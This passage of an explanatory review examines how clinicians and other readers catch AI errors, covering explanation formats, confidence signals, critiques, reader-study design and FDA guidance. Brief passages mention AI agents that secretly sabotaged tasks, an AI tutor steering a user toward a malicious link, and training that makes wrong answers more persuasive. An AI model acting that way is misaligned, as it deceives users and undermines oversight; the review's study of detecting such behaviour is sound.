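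Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and a CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with the group without AI, accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with the single diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12.2 points higher with the reasoning. Only the 12.2-point difference was statistically significant.

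| Format | Cases the AI got wrong (of 20) | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 7 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases with right and with wrong explanations. For the list, the figures refer to the first diagnosis on it.)

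Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the AI's errors. The figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis, so the advantage of the reasoning came from the cases the AI got right. There was also one more of those, because GPT-4 itself did better when it reasoned step by step. One case in 20 could account for up to 5 of the 7 points that separated the two groups. A regression that allowed for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning, but on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, it had no significant advantage. (Those cases leave out the ones where the AI's advice made the most difference, as the researchers point out.)

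The list did badly when the diagnoses were wrong, although seeing alternatives is supposed to keep a physician's mind open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so physicians stop looking for a sixth. The comparison is rough because the formats failed on different cases, some of which may also be harder for people.

More convincing reasoning from a model can lead readers to accept more of its suggestions, whether right or wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers judge 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from a language model. When the reasoning was of higher quality, readers were less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the model mistook a solitary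 fibrous tumour for a synovial sarcoma and described the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing.

In an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a systematically biased AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Heatmaps gave much more protection in the study by Pesapane and colleagues, perhaps because the heatmaps didn't match the altered recommendations.

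### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also collect the evidence and leave the conclusion to the reader. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked online participants whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers tested ten versions of the assistant that showed participants different parts of this work.

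They were most interested in the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where the assistant's confidence was lowest. On these, the majority vote of unassisted participants was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Participants relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and reasoning. When they saw only search results and quotations, the assistant helped them where it was right and did not hurt them where it was wrong. A plausible explanation is that the assistant saves readers the slow work of searching but leaves them to decide what the evidence shows.

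Combining these assisted judgements with the AI's own verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But as participants became more practised, the quotations stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict did harm. A hospital that tests an aid only on new users may therefore overrate it.

Physicians can make some use of sources too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources, and judged whether each source supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where their own answer was wrong, and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of the cases where the advice was wrong. These two rates add up to about 129%, while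 tossing a coin whenever the model disagreed would give about 100%. Still, the physicians gave up about a third of their right answers when the model's advice was wrong. The study compared these results only with unaided answers, so it doesn't show how much the sources contributed.

### Confidence signals

A signal for each output, unlike a general warning to be careful, can show the reader which outputs to doubt. It works only if it tends to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones.

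Qazi and colleagues tested such a signal in their second trial, posted in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw a "nudge" that showed ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it can fail, and an accuracy rating with a traffic light for each recommendation.

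In the design that Qazi and colleagues registered, the light shows three language models' average confidence that the recommendation is correct. The light is red if this average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green if it is 100%.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result averages across the right and the flawed recommendations. If the nudge made no difference on the three right ones, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. That gain was larger if the nudge also made physicians doubt good advice, and smaller if green lights helped them accept it. The score covers all of a physician's reasoning, so it can't be converted into a miss rate. The trial also doesn't show which part of the nudge worked, because physicians saw both parts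 together.

Tests with planted errors may overstate how well a traffic light of this kind works. ChatGPT was one of the three models that rated the recommendations, and it may well recognise an error that researchers inserted into its answer, but it would presumably be more confident about an error of its own. The other two models come from different companies, which helps only as far as they don't make the same mistakes.

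A model's confidence can be useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's confidence in its right and wrong answers. Across 191 questions from eight question sets, the area under the ROC curve was about 0.81, so a right answer usually came with more confidence than a wrong one. On 306 transcripts where the model had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, the area was about 0.50. A traffic-light display based on that confidence would have been as likely to show green for a wrong answer as for a right one. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

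### Showing the two likeliest answers

The same study tested another aid on questions the model was unsure about. Before giving their own answers, online participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Seeing two answers should make it harder to simply copy the AI.

On the 46 test questions that the AI had answered correctly, this raised participants' accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%, a gain of 17.4 points. On the 76 that the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but that gain of 5.3 points was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.2 to +12.7). The miss rate, the share of these 76 questions on which participants still ended up with a wrong answer, was about three quarters.

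The researchers interpret the asymmetry as overreliance. But the wrong suggestions didn't lower accuracy on average, so the result is better evidence that the aid fails to help people catch errors than that it causes new ones. Participants also tended to stick with the first suggestion even when the second was right. The aid seemed to help most when a suggestion was quick to verify, such as when it pointed to one passage in a long story. On tedious questions, people used the suggestion as a shortcut. The participants were not domain experts, and specialists might do better.

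A third arrangement split each question into smaller ones, so that people could answer the parts the model was unsure about. This worked for questions that require looking up several separate facts. It failed on every test transcript about suspicious behaviour. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model wrote ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor could be trusted.

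### Who can see the disagreement

Readers may also follow an AI because they worry about the consequences of wrongly overruling it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether keeping the AI's result in the patient's record makes a difference. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI the first time. The other three times, they saw results they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers had labelled four X-rays with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal".

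| Condition | Missed cancers that the "AI" called normal | Unneeded follow-up where the "AI" saw an abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists followed wrong results somewhat less when they believed that nobody would see those results later. The difference was significant only for unneeded follow-up, where it amounted to about 2 of 40 readings in an analysis of five radiologists. The wrong results did much more harm than deleting them prevented.

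The boxes reduced missed cancers more, which is odd because they appeared only where the AI reported an abnormality, so they couldn't mark a cancer the AI had missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving them more attention for those the AI had wrongly called normal. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing every X-ray for the fourth time.

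Deleting AI results would make it impossible to investigate errors later. If radiologists do worry about being seen to disagree with the AI, a better remedy may be to stop making agreement the safer choice for them. A hospital that reviews only the cases in which a radiologist overruled the AI discourages radiologists from overruling it. The hospital could also review a sample of the cases in which they agreed.

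### AI-written critiques

A critique lists suspected faults, so the reader can examine particular claims instead of searching the whole output. It helps only with the errors it lists. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Critiques may therefore be weakest on omissions, which human readers also have trouble noticing. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to almost everything could have scored well.

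A good critique can also narrow the reader's search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 software developers to review programs with planted faults. The developers did one review alone, one starting from ChatGPT's review, and one starting from a review that listed every planted fault and supposedly came from an AI. On average, they kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT reported, and they looked mainly at the places it mentioned. With ChatGPT's review they found more minor faults than when working alone, but they did not find more of the serious ones. Even the complete list saved them no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

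Newer models would probably find more of the serious faults, which would make the critique more useful, but the reader may still overlook faults that the critique leaves out. A reader could avoid this by reviewing the code before reading the critique, though the review would take longer.

AI critiques also contain false alarms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people with an AI critic wrote more complete critiques than people without one, and reported fewer invented problems than the critic did alone. The people contributed by removing bad objections rather than by finding more errors.

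### The competence limit

All these aids depend on the reader being able to tell a right output from a wrong one by looking closely enough. The *competence limit* is the point beyond which the reader can't do this, for lack of knowledge, source material or time. A family doctor may not know whether a chemotherapy dose is correct. An oncologist would know, but can't verify a summary of a patient's file without the file, or with only twenty seconds to check it.

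Readers' performance without AI gives a first indication of whether they can judge its output. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) asked physicians how to treat complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI advice, they chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). The researchers chose complex cases because their AI did worse on them, so a capable reader would be most valuable there.

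Readers can often recognise a right answer that they couldn't have found themselves, so a test of their competence should have them judge outputs. The evaluator shows the reader right and wrong outputs without a reference answer and requires a verdict on each. If half of the outputs are wrong, a reader who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

The percentage of correct answers can mislead if the mix of good and bad outputs is uneven. In one part of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants read transcripts of AI agents at work and judged whether each agent's behaviour was suspicious. About two thirds of the agents had secretly sabotaged something. Only 43.8% of the answers were right, below the 50% expected from random guessing, but participants may still have had some ability to recognise sabotage. When most transcripts are bad, people who are slow to suspect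 anything can score below half even if they suspect the bad ones more often than the good ones.

Showing the outputs in pairs avoids this problem. The reader sees a right and a wrong version side by side and has to pick the wrong one, so it no longer matters how suspicious the reader is in general. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the share of correct choices depends only on *d′*:

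share correct = Φ(*d′*/√2)

Φ is the inverse of *z* and converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The reader with a *d′* of 1.16 who caught 45% of the planted errors should correctly identify the draft with the error in about 79% of pairs. A reader who scores 50% can't tell the drafts apart, so a stern reminder would only make that reader flag more drafts at random.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because the reader can compare two drafts side by side and see exactly where they differ, whereas in ordinary work the reader has only one draft.

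Repeating the test under better conditions can show what readers lack. If accuracy rises when they have unlimited time, the hospital needs to give them more time or send them fewer outputs. If it rises when they have the full record, the software should display the record. If neither helps, someone else should check the output. An evaluator should still report the result under normal conditions, because a physician who needs an hour to spot the errors is not a safeguard in a clinic that allows two minutes.

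### Explaining the output unaided

Another test is to ask the reader to explain the output without the AI. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced a version of this test for its 2027 meeting by requiring each submission to have a video in which an author explains the work. It did so because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the result.

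STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, the main ideas of the proofs, and the technical difficulties and how the authors overcame them. An author must be visible and give the talk in person, though AI may help with the slides and organisation. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The rule makes it harder to submit something that no author understands, but it isn't a strict test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote and nobody can interrupt a recording. A live examiner could ask which step of the proof would fail without a particular assumption. Similarly, a colleague could put a draft out of a physician's sight, then ask why its advice suits this patient and which symptom would change it.

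People can understand an argument without noticing that it is wrong. Mathematicians have explained proofs they believed were correct but that later turned out to contain errors. An evaluator could test whether people who explain outputs well are also good at checking them by giving the same people outputs with planted errors and comparing the results.

### Checks that do not depend on the reader

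Readers can check some outputs without understanding them. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic. It rejects any proof with an invalid step, however persuasive the proof is, and the check works even if no one can follow the proof.

The reader still has to judge whether the proved statement is the one that matters. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a list of numbers and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet that requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A proof may also assume something about the data that isn't true when people use the program.

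Checking the statement is a much smaller job than reading the proof, and a person who could never follow a thousand pages of formal argument may be able to judge a one-page statement. Readers can still miss errors in the statement, and an evaluator can measure how often they do by removing conditions from correct statements and counting how often readers notice.

Few medical outputs allow a complete check of this kind, but software can do part of the checking. A prescribing system can reject any dose above the maximum, including one a tired physician might miss. The physician still has to decide whether the patient needs the drug.

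## Studies that compare the reader alone, the AI alone and both together

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI wants to know how often its physicians catch a planted error. It also wants to know whether they will make fewer mistakes with the AI than they make now, and whether the AI would do better without them. Answering these last two questions takes three results, ideally on the same cases: the reader alone, the AI alone and both together.

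Radiology has the most developed method for comparing reading with and without AI, the *multi-reader multi-case study*, in which several readers judge the same cases both ways. Using several readers and many cases makes the result less likely to reflect chance or one reader's habits.

### How a reader study works

The FDA's 2022 guidance on detection software describes the study design in enough detail to follow step by step. Suppose a company wants to test software that circles possible tumours on chest X-rays.

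The company first recruits readers who resemble the future users. Five specialists from one teaching hospital would be a poor choice if most buyers are small clinics. The readers practise with the software and the rating scale on X-rays that are not in the test.

Next, the company collects the X-rays. They should come from the kind of patients the software is for, and the developers must not have used them to build it. Taking consecutive patients from each hospital stops anyone from picking favourable cases. A trial in ordinary practice would be most realistic, but it may need too many patients when a disease is rare. Companies therefore often use existing images and add extra ones from patients with the disease, which the FDA allows.

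The study also needs a control arm, usually clinicians reading without the software. For a second-read device, the control can instead be two clinicians reading each X-ray, which makes sense if the hospital would otherwise pay for a second clinician.

Then the company has to choose the order of the readings. In a *sequential* study, the reader judges an X-ray alone, then immediately sees the circles and may revise the answer. This design suits second-read devices and removes the day-to-day variation in how a person reads. But the second answer also benefits from extra time with the image. Readers who know that help is coming may be less careful the first time, which makes the software look better than it is. FDA suggests withholding the circles for a random share of the X-rays and not telling the reader which ones until after the first answer.

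A *crossover* study suits software that shows its circles from the start. The company splits the X-rays at random into two halves. In the first session, each reader judges one half alone and the other half with the software. In the second session, the reader swaps the halves. Being more practised or more tired in one session then affects both conditions equally. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions, so that readers forget the images. A crossover design would have helped the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, in which every reader did the unaided round first.

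The company also sets its statistical analysis and endpoints before the first reading. The endpoints are normally a summary of the ROC curve, plus sensitivity and specificity.

Overjet, a dental software company, ran such a study for software that outlines dark areas around the roots of teeth, which can be a sign of infection. According to the summary of its FDA application, reproduced by the medical-software firm Innolitics, 19 dentists read 379 dental X-rays, half of them with a dark area, in a crossover study with four weeks between readings. With the software, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.048 and sensitivity by 13.6 percentage points, but specificity fell from 83.2% to 76.1%. FDA cleared the software in September 2023.

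The software's effect on the dentists' total errors depends on the share of X-rays that have a dark area. In the study, the dentists made about 3 fewer errors per 100 X-rays with the software. If only one X-ray in ten had a dark area, and sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts, they would make about 5 more errors per 100, because the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra finds. The total would stay the same at a prevalence of about 34%. The software may still be worth using at a lower prevalence, since missing an infection can be worse than rechecking a healthy tooth. The ROC result, which was the study's primary endpoint, would not have shown this trade-off between finds and false alarms on its own.

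### Why a thousand readings are not a thousand observations

The 19 dentists produced 14,402 readings, which are far from independent. A dentist who readily follows the software will do so on hundreds of X-rays, and several dentists may misread the same X-ray if its outline is misleading. FDA therefore asks for confidence intervals that reflect variation among both readers and cases. The intervals should also reflect any disagreement among experts about the reference standard.

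Suppose ten radiologists each read the same 100 scans with and without an AI. Of the 1,000 pairs of readings, 95 change from wrong to right with the AI and 55 from right to wrong, a net gain in accuracy of 4 percentage points. If every pair were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.6 to 6.4 points. Because that interval excludes zero, the company that makes the AI could claim that it improves radiologists' accuracy.

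Now suppose that the true gain varies between readers with a standard deviation of 5 points and between scans with a standard deviation of 17 points. The rest of the variation, with a standard deviation of about 34 points, is specific to the particular reader and scan. The standard error of the average gain then follows from

(standard error)² = 5²/10 + 17²/100 + 34²/1,000 ≈ 6.6

The first term shrinks only with more readers, and the second only with more scans. The standard error is about 2.6 points, so the interval runs from roughly −1 to 9, and the same data no longer rule out the possibility that the AI has no effect. Even with unlimited scans, the margin of error with these ten readers would stay above 3 points, because ten readers are weak evidence of how an eleventh would perform.

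### What an average hides

Suppose that an AI is right on 95% of cases and that readers gain 4 points on these, but lose 32 points on the 5% where it is wrong. Their average gain is

0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 32 = 3.8 − 1.6 = 2.2 points

In 10,000 cases, readers who use the AI get 380 more right where the AI is right and 160 more wrong where it is wrong. The company can truthfully say that its AI makes readers more accurate, but whether patients are better off depends on which cases make up the 160. If the AI tends to fail on fast-growing tumours, the 160 extra errors might do more harm than the 380 extra correct results do good.

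The average gain of 2.2 points also depends on the AI's error rate. If that rate rose from 5% to 11%, for example because a hospital used a different scanner, the gain would disappear even if readers responded to right and wrong outputs as before.

The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* responded in a similar way. They made 736 decisions on questions about skin disease. After seeing the model's answer, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 11.8 percentage points in accuracy. The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the decisions. The physicians' accuracy fell from 52% to 34% on those 92 and rose by 16 points on the other 644.

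That fall is an average of two very different situations. When the physicians' own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they saw no support for the model's answer in the cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported it. This doesn't prove that the citations misled them, because a physician already leaning towards the model's answer may have read its sources more generously.

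### A separate set for the AI's errors

A study of 200 representative cases would contain only about ten errors by this AI, too few to measure the 32-point loss. Adding more cases that the AI got wrong would increase that number, but FDA advises against enriching a study based on the device's performance.

That advice is right for a study that reports a single average, because a company could raise the average by adding cases its AI handled well, and a critic could lower it by adding failures. But following the advice strictly leaves the most important safety question almost unanswered.

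The two aims conflict only if all cases are averaged together. A company could report two separate results. The first would estimate the average effect from a representative set of cases, chosen without regard to the AI's performance. The second would come from a random sample of the AI's actual errors, including both missed abnormalities and false marks. Readers would judge all the cases with and without the AI, in mixed order, without knowing which set each case came from.

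This takes little extra reading. If the company wants 100 AI errors and its 300 representative cases contain about 15, it needs about 85 more. The AI would have to process about 1,700 further cases with known answers to find them, but readers would see only the 85. The company can check that the two results are consistent by using the AI's standalone error rate to weight the loss on wrong outputs and the gain on right ones, as in the 2.2-point example.

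FDA already accepts a similar design, the *stress test*, in which the company adds cases that are unusually hard for clinicians, such as small polyps in a test of software that finds polyps of all sizes. FDA encourages stress tests because they show how the software performs in important subgroups, but warns that they can bias the estimate of the overall benefit. But these cases are a poor substitute for cases that the AI gets wrong, because the AI may be right on most of them.

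An AI-wrong set goes out of date quickly because it contains the errors of only one version of the AI. A developer who gets hold of it can also fix exactly those cases without fixing similar ones. It would help to follow FDA's precautions for any reuse of test cases, which are to keep the cases from developers, log every access and limit how often each case appears. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers also have to save the wrong output and show every reader that text. As in any test with frequent errors, results from the AI-wrong set probably overstate how well readers perform.

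### Helping the reader and beating the better of the two

Readers who use an AI can do better than readers working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it *augmentation* when the human and AI together outperform the human alone, and *synergy* only when they also outperform the AI alone.

If the law requires a physician to make the diagnosis, the relevant measure for the hospital is augmentation. Synergy matters when someone claims that an AI is safe because a physician checks it. If the pair makes more errors than the AI alone, the physician is introducing more errors than they correct.

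A reader study usually doesn't answer the second question, because FDA treats the standalone test as a separate part of the application and the company may run it on different cases. Overjet tested its software alone on 1,147 images, and the confidence interval for specificity ran from 81% to 85%. The dentists who used the software read 379 images, with a specificity of 76.1%. If the two sets were about equally difficult, dentists with the software raised false alarms more often than either the dentists alone or the software alone. This would be expected if they kept the findings they suspected themselves and added some that the software marked. Scoring the software on the same 379 images would have allowed a direct comparison with little extra work.

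Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The pairs did considerably better than the humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

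It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. Where the human was better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same screen layout and an AI with the same accuracy for several tasks, and two of them illustrate the difference:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
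| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the participants who judged hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time, so they also had very little to contribute, as in Lai and Tan's experiment.

Comparing the human and AI together with whichever scored higher alone is slightly biased against the combination. Chance affects both standalone scores, and the higher score tends to be the one that chance helped more. This bias is largest when the human and AI are about equally good, so it can't account for cases like the hotel reviews.

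In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human checks. The result may therefore apply more to this arrangement than to cooperation in general. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). The October 26, 2026 run combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Again, pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

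The second figure is based on much less evidence than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and those 54 may differ from the rest. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The gain over humans may be overstated. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, perhaps because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

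The two analyses disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over humans alone. Splitting the task between human and AI was also associated with larger gains over humans alone, and with better results relative to the better of human or AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses, because experiments that offered explanations may also have differed in other ways.

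Neither average predicts how a particular hospital's pipeline will perform, because over 90% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

### Trials with physicians and language models

The best-known example of a person and an AI together doing worse than the AI alone comes from diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 US physicians late in 2023. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

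Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, this was 16 percentage points higher than the score of physicians without it, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (2 to 30).

Some of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone, which scored 92%, and the physicians who consulted it may come from the instructions GPT-4 received rather than from physicians rejecting good advice. When testing GPT-4 alone, the researchers gave it the whole case together with the questions, using instructions they had refined over several rounds. The physicians had to work out for themselves what to ask. To isolate the reader's contribution, an evaluator should score the same outputs that the readers saw.

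Goh and colleagues accounted for dependence among the 244 completed cases by using a statistical model that allowed for differences in physicians' skill and in the cases' difficulty. The model apparently didn't allow for GPT-4 helping more on some cases than on others, and six cases would hardly have been enough to estimate that variation. The interval is therefore a better guide to how other physicians might do on these six cases than to how physicians would do on other cases.

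Later trials found clearer benefits. Goh and colleagues next tested 92 physicians on decisions about managing patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. *AI Consilium* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 again did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

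Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how physicians and AI work together. They set up GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the physician's, point out where the two disagreed and comment on both. Seventy physicians worked on the same kind of cases as in Goh's first trial. They averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second and 75% with conventional resources only. The paper reports the score for the AI alone as 87% in the results section and 90% in the abstract.

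The pairs' scores did not differ significantly from those of the AI alone, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so a real gap of several points could easily have gone undetected. The trial is stronger evidence that a well-designed exchange helps physicians than that it lets them match the AI.

Its control condition also has the weaknesses of a sequential study, because the 75% came from physicians' first answers, given just before they received the AI's opinion. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent assessment drew on the physician's answers when it had already received them. If so, an AI that goes second may repeat the physician's mistake instead of catching it, and its standalone score overstates how useful it is as a second opinion.

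All these trials used GPT-4. If the pattern in the meta-analyses holds, a stronger AI will help physicians more, but physicians using it will find it harder to outperform the AI alone.

Regulators have not settled what evidence to ask for. The 2022 guidance covers software that marks places on an image, not software that writes a diagnosis. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI. The paper sets no requirements. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it proposes a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on physician training, that combines benchmark tests with clinical confirmation. Benchmarks can measure how the AI performs alone, but the confirmation step won't show whether the device helps readers unless it compares readers with and without the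 device.

### When nobody sees what would have happened

In all these studies, researchers knew the right answer for every case, but in a courtroom they often can't. After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature, without a deposit, or to require cash bail. If someone released on a signature commits a new crime, the decision looks wrong in hindsight, but if the judge requires bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done after a release on signature. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which cases have a known right answer.

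A team that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai found a way to compare judges with and without an AI despite this. As Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, explain, the researchers have to randomise the cases in which the judge sees the AI's recommendation. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Released, no new crime | Released, new crime | Cash bail |
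|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 550 | 150 | 300 |
| Judge with AI | 560 | 120 | 320 |

There were 30 fewer mistaken releases with the AI. Nobody knows how many of the 300 and the 320 bail decisions were unnecessary. But because cases were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. With the AI, the judge released 10 more of them, so 10 fewer must have received bail unnecessarily. The AI therefore prevented 40 wrong decisions in total.

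Judging the AI alone is harder, because it never decided a case. Its recommendation is known for every case, however, and only disagreements with the judge can make a difference. Suppose the judge working alone released 200 people for whom the AI recommended bail, and 50 of them committed a new crime. Following the AI would have corrected 50 decisions and spoiled 150, for 100 additional errors. Suppose also that the judge required bail for 60 people whom the AI would have released. If none of them would have committed a crime, the AI would save 60 errors, and if all of them would have, it would add 60. So the AI alone would make between 40 and 160 more errors than the judge. The exact number remains unknown, but the AI is worse even on the most favourable assumption. (The group in which the judge saw the AI's advice can narrow the range further, if the judge released more people of the same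 kind there.)

The method assumes that the recommendation affects what people do only through the judge's decision. This could be false if a judge told an arrested person their risk score. The method also assumes that recommendations in earlier cases don't influence later cases, and the researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible. Still, a judge who learns from the AI in some cases may apply the lesson in others, which would make the AI look less influential than it is.

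Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores calculated from a person's age and criminal history. The data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 25% of which involved a new crime. Judges who didn't see the assessment's recommendation decided differently from it in slightly more than 30% of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Their decisions did not become significantly more accurate, and the numbers of mistaken releases and unnecessary bail decisions did not change significantly.

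The assessment alone would have required unnecessary bail much more often than the judges did, with no significant difference in mistaken releases. Llama 3, a language model that received the same information, gave similar results.

According to the abstract, replacing the judge with an algorithm makes decisions worse, but this depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Across all cases, the data show the judge to be clearly better only if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Many people would consider the new crime worse, and under their weighting the comparison is inconclusive. The data did not show the algorithm to be better under any weighting the researchers tried.

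The figures also call for caution because they are interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. In addition, a release counts as a mistake whenever a new crime follows, even if cash bail would not have prevented it, for example because the person would have paid and gone free.

In breast screening, a biopsy normally follows only if a radiologist recalls the patient, so missed cancers may go uncounted. A screening programme could randomise which mammograms a radiologist reads with AI. Both groups would then contain about the same number of cancers, so every additional cancer found with the AI would mean one fewer missed, even if nobody followed up the patients who weren't recalled.

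## Whether study results hold in daily practice

When a hospital buys an AI based on a reader study, its staff may not respond to the AI much as the study's readers did, even if the study was well designed. Those readers knew they were in a study, saw far more disease than they see at work, and made no decisions that affected patients. The hospital's staff will also use the AI for years, while their habits, their workload and the software change.

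### How a study differs from the clinic

When disease is much more common in a study than among real patients, readers who notice or guess this may read differently, which would make the study's estimate of their accuracy wrong. FDA calls this *context bias*. For example, the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers in a laboratory session where half of the mammograms showed cancer than they did at work.

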